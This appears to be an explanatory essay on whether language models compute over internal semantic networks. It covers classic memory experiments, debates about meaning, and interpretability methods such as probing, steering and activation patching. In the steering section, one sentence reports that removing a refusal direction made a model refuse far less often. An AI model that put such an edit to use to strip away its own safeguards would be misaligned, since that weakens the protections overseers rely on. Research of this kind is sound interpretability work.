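# Whether language models reason over an internal semantic network, and how the claim is tested

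## What would it mean for a language model to compute over a semantic network?

A semantic network is a graph that represents knowledge. Its nodes stand for concepts or entities, and its labelled links stand for relations between them, such as "canary is a bird". Computer scientists and psychologists developed the idea in the 1960s, partly as a theory of human memory and partly as a way to give computer programs general knowledge. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody writes a semantic network into it, yet it answers questions about canaries, relatives and state capitals, and researchers disagree about how. One explanation, the relational account, is that the model represents concepts and the relations between them, and reaches its answers by operating on those relations. Rival explanations are that the answers come from statistical patterns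 over word sequences, or from a large collection of narrow rules.

"Compute over a semantic network" can mean several things, and a model might do only some of them. Older work on semantic networks helps separate these meanings, because researchers had to decide what a node was, what a link was, and what counted as using either.

### Graph memories and the canary

The starting point is a program that Ross Quillian described in *Semantic Memory* (1966), a report for the US Air Force. According to Davies (1998), who summarises the version published in 1968, Quillian was asking what would be a reasonable view of how a person's memory organises the meanings of words. The program's first task was to compare and contrast two English words. Each word had a node with labelled links to other nodes, and the program searched outward from both words until the searches met. The path through the meeting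 point showed how the two meanings were related.

Many such systems followed. Schubert (1976), in *Extending the expressive power of semantic networks*, thought their uses too informal and varied for one precise definition to fit them all. The best-known version is the hierarchy that Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins proposed in 1969 as a model of human memory. An "is a" link runs from canary to bird and another from bird to animal. Other links attach properties to these nodes, recording that a canary is yellow, a bird has wings and an animal breathes. The network stores each property once, at the most general node to which it applies, a principle that Collins and Quillian called cognitive economy. It stores exceptions at the node for the particular concept, so the ostrich node records that ostriches cannot fly.

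This network doesn't link "canary" or "bird" directly to "breathes", so a search to confirm that a canary can breathe has to start at canary and move up through bird to animal. If human memory works like that, and each step takes time, people should be slower to confirm facts stored further up. Collins and Quillian tested this prediction by timing how quickly people pressed one of two buttons to judge short sentences true or false. The example sentences in the table come from Langston's lecture notes, *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*.

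| Links to climb | Category sentence | Property sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary is a canary. | A canary is yellow. |
| 1 | A canary is a bird. | A canary has wings. |
| 2 | A canary is an animal. | A canary can breathe. |

Response times rose with the number of levels. Baylor University's course text *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions* gives an increase of about 75 milliseconds per level for both category and property sentences. The experiment became famous because this regularity looked like a direct measurement of a person moving through a graph.

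Some later results did not fit the hierarchy. Langston notes that people confirm "a horse is an animal" faster than "a horse is a mammal", although "mammal" is the nearer category. People also agree more quickly that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, although each is one link from "bird". A competing theory from the 1970s dropped the links and represented each concept as a set of features. Under this theory, a person judges whether an airedale is an animal by checking how much the features of the two concepts overlap.

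One difficulty is that experimenters can't control what people already know about familiar words. Someone may have memorised that killer whales breathe air, for example, and so have no need to infer it from their being mammals. *Semantic Memory Redux*, by Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, avoided this problem by teaching people invented material. In the first experiment, the hierarchy was only implicit in the features of coloured shapes. The second taught nested categories of artificial bugs, and the third taught a whole tree of new categories. The pattern that the hierarchy predicts appeared only in the fourth, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of new category names. The paper concludes that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences from it, but find this difficult and avoid it whenever possible.

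A language model can reach the same correct answer by quite different processes, and an accuracy score doesn't show which one it used. It might answer that canaries breathe by following two links, from canary to bird and from bird to animal, by recalling a stored fact about canaries, or by judging that canaries resemble other things that breathe.

Collins and Elizabeth Loftus loosened the theory's hierarchy in 1975. In their version, more closely related concepts have shorter links between them. Reading a word activates its node, and activation spreads outward along the links, weakening as it goes, until it meets activation from another node. This process, called spreading activation, accounts for priming. In Baylor University's illustration, a person takes about 600 milliseconds to recognise NURSE as a word, but about 550 if DOCTOR came just before. Anderson (1983) added that a node with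 many links sends less activation along each one, which slows retrieval.

The revision explained more of the data, but Langston objects that a model flexible enough to fit nearly everything predicts less. Priming also measures only how near two concepts are, not how they are related. DOCTOR speeds up responses to NURSE whether the link between them is "works with", "is a kind of" or "often occurs in the same sentence as". Evidence that a system holds related concepts close together is therefore not enough to show that it holds a semantic network.

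### What makes a link a relation

Woods (1975) argued in *What's in a Link* that the links in a semantic network are not self-explanatory, even though they look that way in a drawing. Suppose a programmer creates a node with two links, one to TELEPHONE as its category and one to BLACK as a modifier. The drawing doesn't show whether the node stands for the concept of a black telephone or records the claim that telephones are black. If it records a claim, the drawing doesn't show whether the claim covers all telephones or only some.

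In his second example, a node for John has two links. One, labelled HEIGHT, points to "6 feet", and the other, labelled HIT, points to Mary. The two arrows look alike, but the first gives the value of one of John's attributes, and the second represents something John did to somebody. A program that handled both in the same way would draw absurd conclusions from one of them. The programmer must therefore either mark the two kinds of link and write procedures that treat each correctly, or find one interpretation that covers both. Woods wrote that this can't be left to the reader's intuition, because the machine has to treat the arrows correctly without it. His later essay *Meaning and Links* extended these ideas to frames, tables, records and other data structures that have no arrows.

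A link in a semantic network gets its meaning from how the system uses it. A researcher can usually find some arrangement of numbers inside a language model that lines up with "canary", "bird" and "animal", and can draw arrows between them. Those arrows are only the researcher's interpretation unless some computation in the model uses them as "is a" links.

Woods also asked which relations a memory should store. A kinship program that Robert Lindsay wrote in 1963 recorded only family units of parents and their children. It answered questions about uncles by looking up the brothers of the father and mother. This scheme was compact, but it could not record "Harry is John's uncle", because the program had no way to tell whether to enter Harry as a brother of John's father or of his mother. Woods concluded that a memory must store some uncle relations directly and leave others to be deduced.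 Anything that learns from ordinary text should have a similar mixture of stored and deduced facts, because some facts about canaries appear thousands of times and others hardly ever.

### Relations with no links to point at

Lindsay and Quillian each decided in advance what kinds of link their programs could store. Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, used kinship to show that a neural network could learn relations from examples and store them without separate links. He relied on a distinction between local and distributed representations. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each entity, so the wiring mirrors the structure of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and every unit takes part in the patterns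 of many entities.

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) yield 104 facts of the form person, relation, person. The network receives the first two terms and must supply the third. Given Colin and "has aunt", it should activate the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

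The input had one unit for each person and one for each relation, so that no two people began more alike than any other two. The 24 person units fed a group of 6 units, and the 12 relation units fed another group of 6. These passed activity to a layer of 12, then to a layer of 6, and then to 24 output units, one per person. Each unit *j* adds up the outputs *y* of the units below it, multiplied by the weights *w* on the connections, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

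xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ,  yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

Hinton trained the network with back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) introduced to a wide readership. The procedure measures the error as half the sum of squared differences between the actual and desired outputs, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every weight to reduce it. Hinton used 100 of the 104 facts for training and passed through them 1,500 times. By the end, every correct output unit had an activation above 0.8, and all the others were below 0.2.

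In Hinton's network, the 6 units that encoded people learned to represent properties that did not appear in the input. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so across those units each English person had nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the corresponding place in the family tree. Another unit encoded generation, with an intermediate level for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the 6 encoded the person's sex, probably because the relation alone determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is female regardless of whose aunt she is). One of the units that encoded relations did represent the sex of the answer.

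With features like these, a network can store facts as general tendencies, which Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old and the relation is "has husband", then the answer is probably an old person too. A single unit that encodes this tendency contributes to many facts, and the tendency also applies to a person whose husband the training data never mentioned.

Hinton tested the network on the 4 facts he had left out of training. He ran the procedure twice from different random starting weights. With a threshold of 0.5 between "on" and "off", one network got all 4 right and the other got 3. A table of memorised facts would have failed on all 4. Simple correlation between input person and output person would have favoured wrong answers, because in training those people had occurred only with other answers. The networks could infer the held-out facts because the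 trees constrain one another. In an example from the lecture *Learning to predict the next word*, if Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, then James's wife is Victoria.

Eight test answers are a small basis for any conclusion, and the outputs were less clear-cut than on the training facts. In every test case, the network also tended slightly to activate the matching person in the other family because the two trees shared weights. It generalised less well when many facts were missing from training. Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding* later reported a different method that did better on family relationships than any previously published one.

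The experiment still changes what one should look for, because the network has no separate link from Colin to his aunt. That fact is stored jointly across weights that also store all the other facts. In 2004, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland trained a related network on objects and their properties, and Murphy and colleagues point out that it has no node for the concept of a canary. The network answers questions about the category hierarchy correctly without following links from one category name to the next, since it has none. Instead, its internal patterns activate "bird", "has wings" and "breathes" directly and to varying degrees.

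### What a transformer adds

Today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that differs from Hinton's mainly in scale and in working on running text. The text first goes through a step that cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. The vector at one token position and layer is called an activation. (The word has little to do with the activation that spreads through Collins and Loftus's network.)

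Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant each earlier token is and combines the information at those positions, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward part then passes the vector at each position separately through a small network of the kind Hinton used, though far wider. Both parts add their results to the vector they received, so information accumulates from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the process again.

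Training adjusts the weights by back-propagation to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The family-tree task already has this form, since the network takes two terms of a fact and predicts the third. But a transformer's training text mixes facts with everything else people write, and nobody sorts it into people and relations beforehand.

In this design, a semantic network could exist in two places, the weights and the activations. Training fixes the weights, which stay the same for every text the model later processes, so a network there would hold general knowledge such as "birds have wings". The model computes new activations for each text, so a network there would hold the relations described in the current prompt and would be gone afterwards. A single question may need both. One example in Baylor University's course text is the question of whether an oxynotel can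 fly, given that an oxynotel is a bird. The prompt supplies the link from oxynotel to bird, and the model has to get the link from bird to flying from its weights.

### The claim in four parts

We can use these distinctions to split the claim that a language model computes over a semantic network into four smaller claims, stated below for the canary network.

1. *The nodes are there.* When the model processes text about canaries, its activations contain something that stands for canary, and likewise for bird and animal. Hinton's network shows that this need not be a single unit. It does have to be the same thing across different wordings, or it represents the word and not the concept.

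2. *The links are there.* The model holds "canary is a bird" as a relation with a type and a direction. Mere closeness between "canary" and "bird" would not do, since it cannot distinguish "is a" from "sits next to in many sentences", and it runs equally well from bird to canary. By Woods's standard, some process in the model must also treat the link as that relation.

3. *Answers come from following the links.* Asked whether a canary breathes, the model gets from canary to bird, from bird to animal, and from animal to breathing, and each step supplies what the next one needs. If something altered the intermediate step, so that the model had "fish" where it should have "bird", the answers that depend on it should change to match.

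4. *The structure carries over to new cases.* Told that an oxynotel is a bird, the model extends to it what holds of birds in general, though no training text ever mentioned an oxynotel.

A model can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. It could satisfy the first two and still answer the question about breathing from a fact it stored whole, without using the links. It could also meet the fourth through overlapping features, as Rogers and McClelland's network might, without taking any intermediate step. Hinton's family-tree network does well on the first, since its units encode generation and branch of the family. It holds relations in the sense that it responds correctly to each of the twelve, and it got 7 of its 8 test answers right. It wasn't tested on the third, because every question Hinton gave it named one person and one relation, and it answered in a single pass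 through its layers.

The third part is the strongest, and it is what people most often mean when they say that a model reasons. It should not be treated as a minimum requirement, though. The people Murphy and colleagues tested avoided climbing the hierarchy when they could, and nobody infers from this that they had no concept of an animal. Similarly, a language model that answers a familiar question in one step may still be able to follow links. Testing whether it can requires a question whose answer it is unlikely to have stored whole.

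## What else could the model be doing, and what does each account predict?

The text-transformation account holds that statistical patterns over word sequences explain a language model's output, and that nothing inside the model stands for concepts or the world. This is a stronger claim than "it only transforms text", which is true of every language model because they all take in text and return text. That weaker claim would be true even of a model that looked up its answers in a graph like Quillian's. Rival accounts disagree with the text-transformation account about what happens between the prompt and the answer.

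Much of the published debate is about whether a model's words mean anything, which is a separate question from whether it reasons over an internal semantic network. The two debates share terms and many participants, so it helps to discuss meaning first.

### The octopus and the coconut

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Bender (2024), in slides restating their definitions, gives marks on a page and bytes as examples of form, and defines meaning as a relationship between linguistic form and something outside language. In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus listens in on two people on land and learns to use their words as they do, without ever seeing what they talk about. If the octopus had to pick out a coconut, knowing which words usually accompany "coconut"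 wouldn't help, because it knows those words only from the words that accompany them.

The octopus example is a strong argument against the idea that text alone teaches which object a word refers to, but it doesn't settle whether an internal semantic network exists. The octopus could have a complete network in which a coconut is a fruit and fruits grow on plants, answer questions by following the links, and still not recognise a coconut.

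In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue for conceptual role theory, the view that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts and that reference is an optional part of its role. They reject the premise that reference determines meaning, because people understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Even a concrete term such as "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and it would still be a stamp because of its relations to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this view, the octopus lacks the part of "coconut" that concerns appearance but has other parts of the concept.

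Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, similarly suggests that meaning arises from a network of connections between a linguistic form and objects or other linguistic forms. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has a reasonable idea of what the word means, but a person who has only heard that it is like an oboe also has some idea, because they can connect the word to India, reeds and music. A reader who has met the word only in a story about a wedding may know cultural connections that the person who held the instrument does not. Manning concludes that, by this definition, language models undoubtedly learn meanings.

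These influential arguments support only part of the relational account. Manning's conclusion follows from his definition. Piantadosi and Hill rely mostly on evidence that models succeed at tasks that call for relations between concepts, and that the similarities between words inside models resemble those that people report. But a model could succeed at such tasks in several ways, and similarity between two words doesn't show that the model links them by a relation with a type and a direction. Neither work shows that a model gets from "canary" to "breathing" in steps.

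Piantadosi and Hill point out that if meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another, nobody can determine what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective. They also explain why text might be enough to learn from. People's concepts generated the text, much as gravity generates the moon's movements, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text. They cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single changing measurement. This makes it plausible that text contains enough information, but it doesn't show that training on text extracts it.

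### Five positions on semantics

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates two things that a model might have. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns relations between words and the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

1. Language models have only syntax. Søgaard places the philosopher John Searle here, along with Bender and Koller.
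2. They have inferential semantics but not referential semantics, which is how he reads Piantadosi and Hill.
3. They have both, because the arrangement of their internal representations matches the arrangement of the things that words refer to.
4. They have both, because their training text connects them to a community of speakers.
5. They all have inferential semantics, but only chatbots can refer, because people's feedback during training connects them to speakers.

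Søgaard uses translation to support the idea that matching arrangements can secure reference. Researchers can align the word representations of two languages without a dictionary, then extract a dictionary from the alignment. He thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only relations within text. He calls this weak referential semantics because it connects words to other representations of the world, not to the world itself. The argument from community is that a model may inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text, much as people inherit it from one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the Andromeda galaxy, which we can talk about without having seen it because other people's use has given the name a history.

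Søgaard defends a sixth position, in which both internal structure and outside connections contribute to reference. He argues against reserving reference for chatbots by imagining a model that already handles dialogue so well that chatbot training changes none of its weights. That view would imply that the chatbot understands language but the identical model it came from does not. His argument against relying on outside connections alone involves two models that learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door". One comes to associate "door" with "slams" and the other with "Benny". The first seems to understand better, but both have the same connection to the sentence's author, so that connection can't explain the difference.

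*Why machines do not understand*, a 2023 reply to an earlier paper by Søgaard, disputes the idea of inferential semantics altogether. It argues that relations between words result from people using language to talk about reality, so a model that handles only the relations gives an illusion of semantics. That may be a good reason not to use the word "semantics", but the model could still have the relations, just as someone who has never seen a coastline can copy the distances on a map of it.

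Evidence that a model holds a network of relations would count against the claim that it has only syntax, but would leave open whether its words refer to things in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which natural language processing researchers split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

One step in Søgaard's argument concerns mechanism. He says that anyone who denies models inferential semantics must suppose that the models memorised all their inferences. Models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to compress it, and he thinks the compressed form is a world model. By this he means a graph over concepts, with wide coverage and recognisable relations, which is close to a semantic network. But a large collection of general rules would also compress the text and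 cover new cases, without forming a graph.

### Parrots and Markov chains

The best-known statement of the text-transformation account is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as a system that haphazardly stitches together stretches of language from its training text, using probabilities to choose the pieces without any reference to meaning. The paper therefore calls the model a stochastic, or random, parrot. Bender's later post *Stochastic Parrots* describes systems that closely model which bits of words tend to occur together.

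In its simplest form, this idea describes an n-gram model, which counts how often each sequence of *n* words occurs. Such a model completes "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat" according to how often each followed those words in its training text. It has no representation of the concept of a dog. Today's models certainly don't store such counts, so the account needs a broader notion of a statistical pattern.

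Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, supplies one. A model can read at most some number *L* of tokens at once, and it uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token. Mathematicians call a process of this kind an order-*L* Markov chain, and the function from contexts to probabilities a Markov kernel. Written κ(y | x), the kernel gives the probability of continuation *y* after context *x*. Højer then describes apparent reasoning as two regularities in the kernel:

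- If a rewording *t* preserves the logic of *x*, the probabilities should barely change: distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε.
- If *y* follows from *x* by some rule of logic, it should be almost certain: κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ.

A perfectly consistent reasoner would have ε and δ equal to zero. Training rewards a model for matching its text, which doesn't force either number to zero. Højer concludes that a model's "logic" consists of regularities picked up from data, with no guarantee of consistency, and that "inference" in the statistical sense is a better word for it than "reasoning". His position paper proposes experiments on small transformers trained with controlled synthetic data but does not run them.

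A model that uses a semantic network can also fit the Markov description, which specifies the probability of each output given the input but not how the model computes it. Imagine a program that stores the canary hierarchy as an explicit graph. It reads the last *L* tokens, finds the question in them, follows the links from canary to bird to animal, and assigns a probability of 1 to "yes". This program is an order-*L* Markov kernel. A table that listed the program's answer for every context would have exactly the same kernel, and so the same ε and δ.

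No real model could be such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, the number of possible contexts is 50,000 to the power of 1,000, or 1 followed by about 4,699 zeros. A model has to compute its probabilities in a far more compact way, and the accounts disagree about how it does so. Højer acknowledges that the kernel is implicit and that this obscures its structure, but replies that the system is still optimised to give the most likely next token. Hinton's family-tree network had a similar objective, learning only to supply the third term of a fact, yet it developed a unit that encoded a person's generation.

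The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, quoted in Klein's *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025), call this general mistake the "re-description fallacy". It consists of arguing that a system can't have some capacity because one can also describe its operations in more deflationary terms. Højer's point about guarantees still holds despite this criticism. Inconsistent answers are evidence against a flawless search through a graph, but they are compatible with an incomplete graph or an unreliable search.

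Klein's argument would exclude more, because it concerns the processing itself. He defines a data format by the operations it allows and by what those operations leave unchanged, so a picture of a graph does not count as a graph. (Woods set a similar requirement for links.) Klein argues that a transformer's activations support at best a list-like format, whereas human language needs something richer, such as a graph. But programmers routinely build graphs from simpler formats by adding suitable procedures. Klein discusses such derived formats, and whether a transformer learns the necessary procedures is partly an empirical question. He archived the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with, though he stood by its general argument.

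### Many rules, or a picture of the situation

On the heuristics account, a model contains more than word counts, but its contents don't form a unified structure. A model might have one rule that favours "yes" when a question asks whether a pet breathes, and another that favours "wings" near words such as "nest" and "feathers". Each rule improves prediction on its own, so training rewards it whether or not it fits with the others. Bender cites studies in which language models did well on tests by exploiting accidental regularities in the test data, as one would expect if they relied on such rules. Researchers have also found evidence of such rules in models trained on board games.

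Hinton's micro-inferences show how hard it can be to separate this account from the relational one. "An old person's husband is probably old" is a narrow rule, but in his network it drew on a feature for generation that many other rules shared. The two accounts differ in how much the rules share. If every answer about canaries depends on the same representation of "bird", changing that representation should alter all of them, but if each rule has its own cue, most of the answers should stay the same.

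On the world-model account, a model represents the current state of some domain and how that state changes. Suppose that in a story, somebody opens a canary's cage and the bird flies out. A model that tracks the situation can use one representation to answer whether the cage is empty, where the canary is and what the owner might do next. A collection of separate rules would need to cover each question. A semantic network instead holds general facts such as "a canary is a bird", which stay true throughout the story. A model could have a good network of general facts and still fail to track the canary, or the reverse.

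### Several mechanisms at once

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues for a mixed account that distinguishes three kinds of understanding. One of these, conceptual understanding, consists of features, which are patterns in the activations that bring together different descriptions of the same thing. The paper's main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in every conversation, and even named it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. This is good evidence for a node that affects the output, but it doesn't show any links from that node to others.

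Links belong to what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, which covers knowing facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracking changes. In what they call principled understanding, a model replaces many memorised facts with a circuit, a group of connected components that carries out a general procedure. They support this second idea with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later in training, abruptly starts to succeed on new ones. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, which a growing store of word counts would not explain. But the best-known cases come from small networks trained on narrow tasks, so they show what training can produce, not what a large language model has learned about birds.

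Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model can use several mechanisms in parallel, which makes its understanding unlike a person's. More than one account can therefore be true of the same model. It might recall that canaries breathe, apply a rule of thumb about pets, and follow links when it meets an oxynotel. A test result supports an account for the kind of question tested, and other kinds may need a different account.

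### Where the predictions differ

Five kinds of test can help to separate the accounts, and the canary and the family trees illustrate them.

- **New names.** The prompt replaces "canary" with "oxynotel" and states that an oxynotel is a bird.
- **Altered step.** A researcher edits the activations during a run, putting "fish" where the model had "bird".
- **Reversed relation.** A model that learned who Colin's mother is has to name Victoria's son.
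- **Detour.** A story says that canaries are not birds but are still animals, which blocks the usual path to "breathes" and leaves another open.
- **Missing text.** The training text contains the facts that imply an answer, but never the answer.

The table gives the simplest version of each account, so some results will be less decisive than they look. A text-transformation account that allows patterns with blanks, such as "an X is a bird, so an X has wings", also predicts success with new names. The more abstract its patterns become, the less it differs from the relational account. Failure on reversed relations is also ambiguous, because links in a semantic network have a direction, and a system may store a link in a form it can follow only one way.

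| Test | Text-transformation | Heuristics | Relational | World model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Accuracy falls, since the names have no history in the training text | Accuracy holds where rules ignore names and drops elsewhere | Accuracy holds if the prompt supplies the links | Accuracy holds if the prompt describes the same situation |
| Altered step | No systematic change, since there is no such step | Answers change only where a rule uses the altered feature | All answers that depend on the step change to match | Answers change to match the altered state, including what happens next |
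| Reversed relation | Fails unless the text also has the reverse wording | Works for relations that have a rule for reversal | Works if the model can follow the link both ways | Works if one state fixes both directions, as with "north of" and "south of" |
| Detour | Continues along the familiar sequence | Fails outside the cases that the rules fit | Finds another path if the links for it exist | Finds another route from the current state |
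| Missing text | Falls back on common phrases | Correct only where a general rule covers the case | Correct if the model holds and can combine every link needed | Correct if the answer follows from the represented state |

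## How can one tell whether a network is in the model or only in the analysis?

In the altered-step test, researchers put "fish" where the model had "bird" and see which answers change. They first have to decide which pattern in the model's activations counts as "bird", because an activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers. A poor choice can produce a network that exists only in their analysis. There are several methods for finding these patterns, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

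### Finding "bird" in the activations

The simplest method is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many sentences about animals, records the activation *h* at the animal's name in one layer, and labels each activation "bird" or "not bird". The probe is a small classifier that learns from these examples while the model's own weights stay fixed:

p(bird | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

The product *w*·*h* multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so *w* defines a direction in activation space. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain information that separates birds from other animals, and a weighted sum can extract it.

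However, the probe may have learned the property itself. With enough examples, it could learn one by one that "canary", "robin" and "ostrich" go with the label "bird", and use the activations only to tell which word it is dealing with. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task keeps the same words but gives each one a random label. For animals, a researcher could toss a coin for each name, so that "canary" and "salmon" are always "heads" and "robin" is always "tails". Nothing about animals predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which name got which. Selectivity measures how much better the probe does on the real task:

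selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe scores 95% on birds and 92% on the coin tosses. Its selectivity is only 3 points, so the 95% is weak evidence about the model. If it scored 95% and 55%, more of its accuracy on birds would have to come from the model's activations. Testing the probe on animals absent from its training examples guards against the same problem.

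Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a thought experiment in which a copy of a language model has one extra neuron. This neuron encodes whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender perfectly from it, yet the copy would behave exactly like the original on every input.

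One can also find a direction without training a classifier, by taking the difference between two averages:

d = (mean of h over birds) − (mean of h over fish)

This is called a difference-in-means direction. Researchers often use such directions for steering, in which they add a multiple of *d* to the activation during a run and let the model continue from there:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α pushes the model towards "bird" and a negative one towards "fish". *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made refusals much rarer, and adding it made them more common.

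Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, which a probe cannot show, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction in that way. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) mentions findings that some steering vectors work although nobody can read the property back from them, and that the vector for a given effect is not unique unless the researcher also fixes a reference point. If a push towards "fish" makes the model stop mentioning the canary's wings, the model might now be treating the canary as a fish, or the push might only favour words that often appear near "fish", which would fit the text-transformation account.

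### Replacing "bird" with "fish"

Activation patching avoids inventing new activations, because it takes them from another run of the same model. The researcher runs the model on a question about a canary (the clean run) and on the same question about a salmon. The model then answers the canary question again, but this time the researcher copies in the salmon run's activation at one layer and token position. The effect of the patch is the drop in the probability of the original answer:

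effect = P(answer in the clean run) − P(answer in the patched run)

If the probability that the model answers "yes" to "Does a canary have wings?" falls from 0.95 to 0.15, the effect is 0.80. Repeating the procedure at every layer and position shows where the model holds the information this answer depends on.

But a whole activation carries everything that distinguishes a salmon from a canary at that point, including colour, habitat and name. A model with no state for "bird" that had only stored the fact that canaries have wings would respond to this patch in the same way. A more informative experiment replaces only the part of the activation that represents the category, with the result predicted in advance.

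Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The operation is the same as activation patching, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out. The difference lies in what researchers compare it with. They write down an algorithm that the model might be running, such as "find the animal's category, then look up the category's properties". They replace the category in the algorithm and the corresponding part of the activation in the model, and check whether both give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which they agree:

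IIA = (number of pairs where model and algorithm agree after the replacement) / (number of pairs tested)

Each pair has a base input (here, the canary question) and a source input that supplies the new value (here, the salmon question). The underlying idea is causal abstraction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) states that a simpler causal model describes a language model if matching interventions on the two lead to the same output.

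The researcher still has to find the part of the activation that holds the category. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns it. In the version that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes, training produces a matrix *R* whose few columns mark out a small subspace of the activation. The intervention then copies over only what lies in that subspace:

h′ = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

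Everything outside the subspace stays as it was in the canary run. Training adjusts *R* so that the model's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, without changing the model's weights.

If a model does follow the canary network, replacing "bird" with "fish" should have these results.

| Question about the canary | Where the network stores the answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
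| Is it yellow? | canary | yes | yes |
| Does it have wings? | bird | yes | no |
| Does it have gills? | fish | no | yes |
| Can it breathe? | animal | yes | yes |
| How many letters are in its name? | nowhere | six | six |

The answers about wings and gills should change in opposite directions, which wouldn't happen if the edit only made the model say "no" more often. The questions about colour and spelling check that the model is still answering about a canary. If the prompt also mentions a robin, the model should still say that the robin has wings, since the edit applies only to the canary.

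Replacing "bird" with "fish" can't test the link from "bird" to "animal" because fish are also animals, so the canary still breathes after the edit. Replacing "bird" with "tool" would test it, because a model that follows the link should then output that the canary is not an animal and does not breathe. If it still outputs that canaries breathe, it has probably stored that fact directly with "canary" or reached "animal" by a route that doesn't pass through "bird".

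The edit also has to come after the layers that compute "bird" and before the layers that use it. When an edit has no effect, the researcher may simply have chosen the wrong layer.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

Unlike all these methods, sparse autoencoders don't require someone to name "bird" before looking for it. They address superposition, in which a model can store more features than an activation has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. As a result, any single number in the activation may be involved in representing many features.

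A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as the sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. The version in Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, has two steps:

c = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec c + b_pre

The first step gives each dictionary entry a value, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The second approximately reconstructs the original activation *h* from the remaining values, and training makes this copy, ĥ, as close to *h* as possible. Each entry of *c* is a candidate feature, and researchers work out what it responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet came from an autoencoder of this general type.

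Researchers replace the feed-forward parts of a model's layers with similar networks called transcoders, then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the final answer. They draw the results as an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and the weighted arrows are contributions. One well-known attribution graph leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

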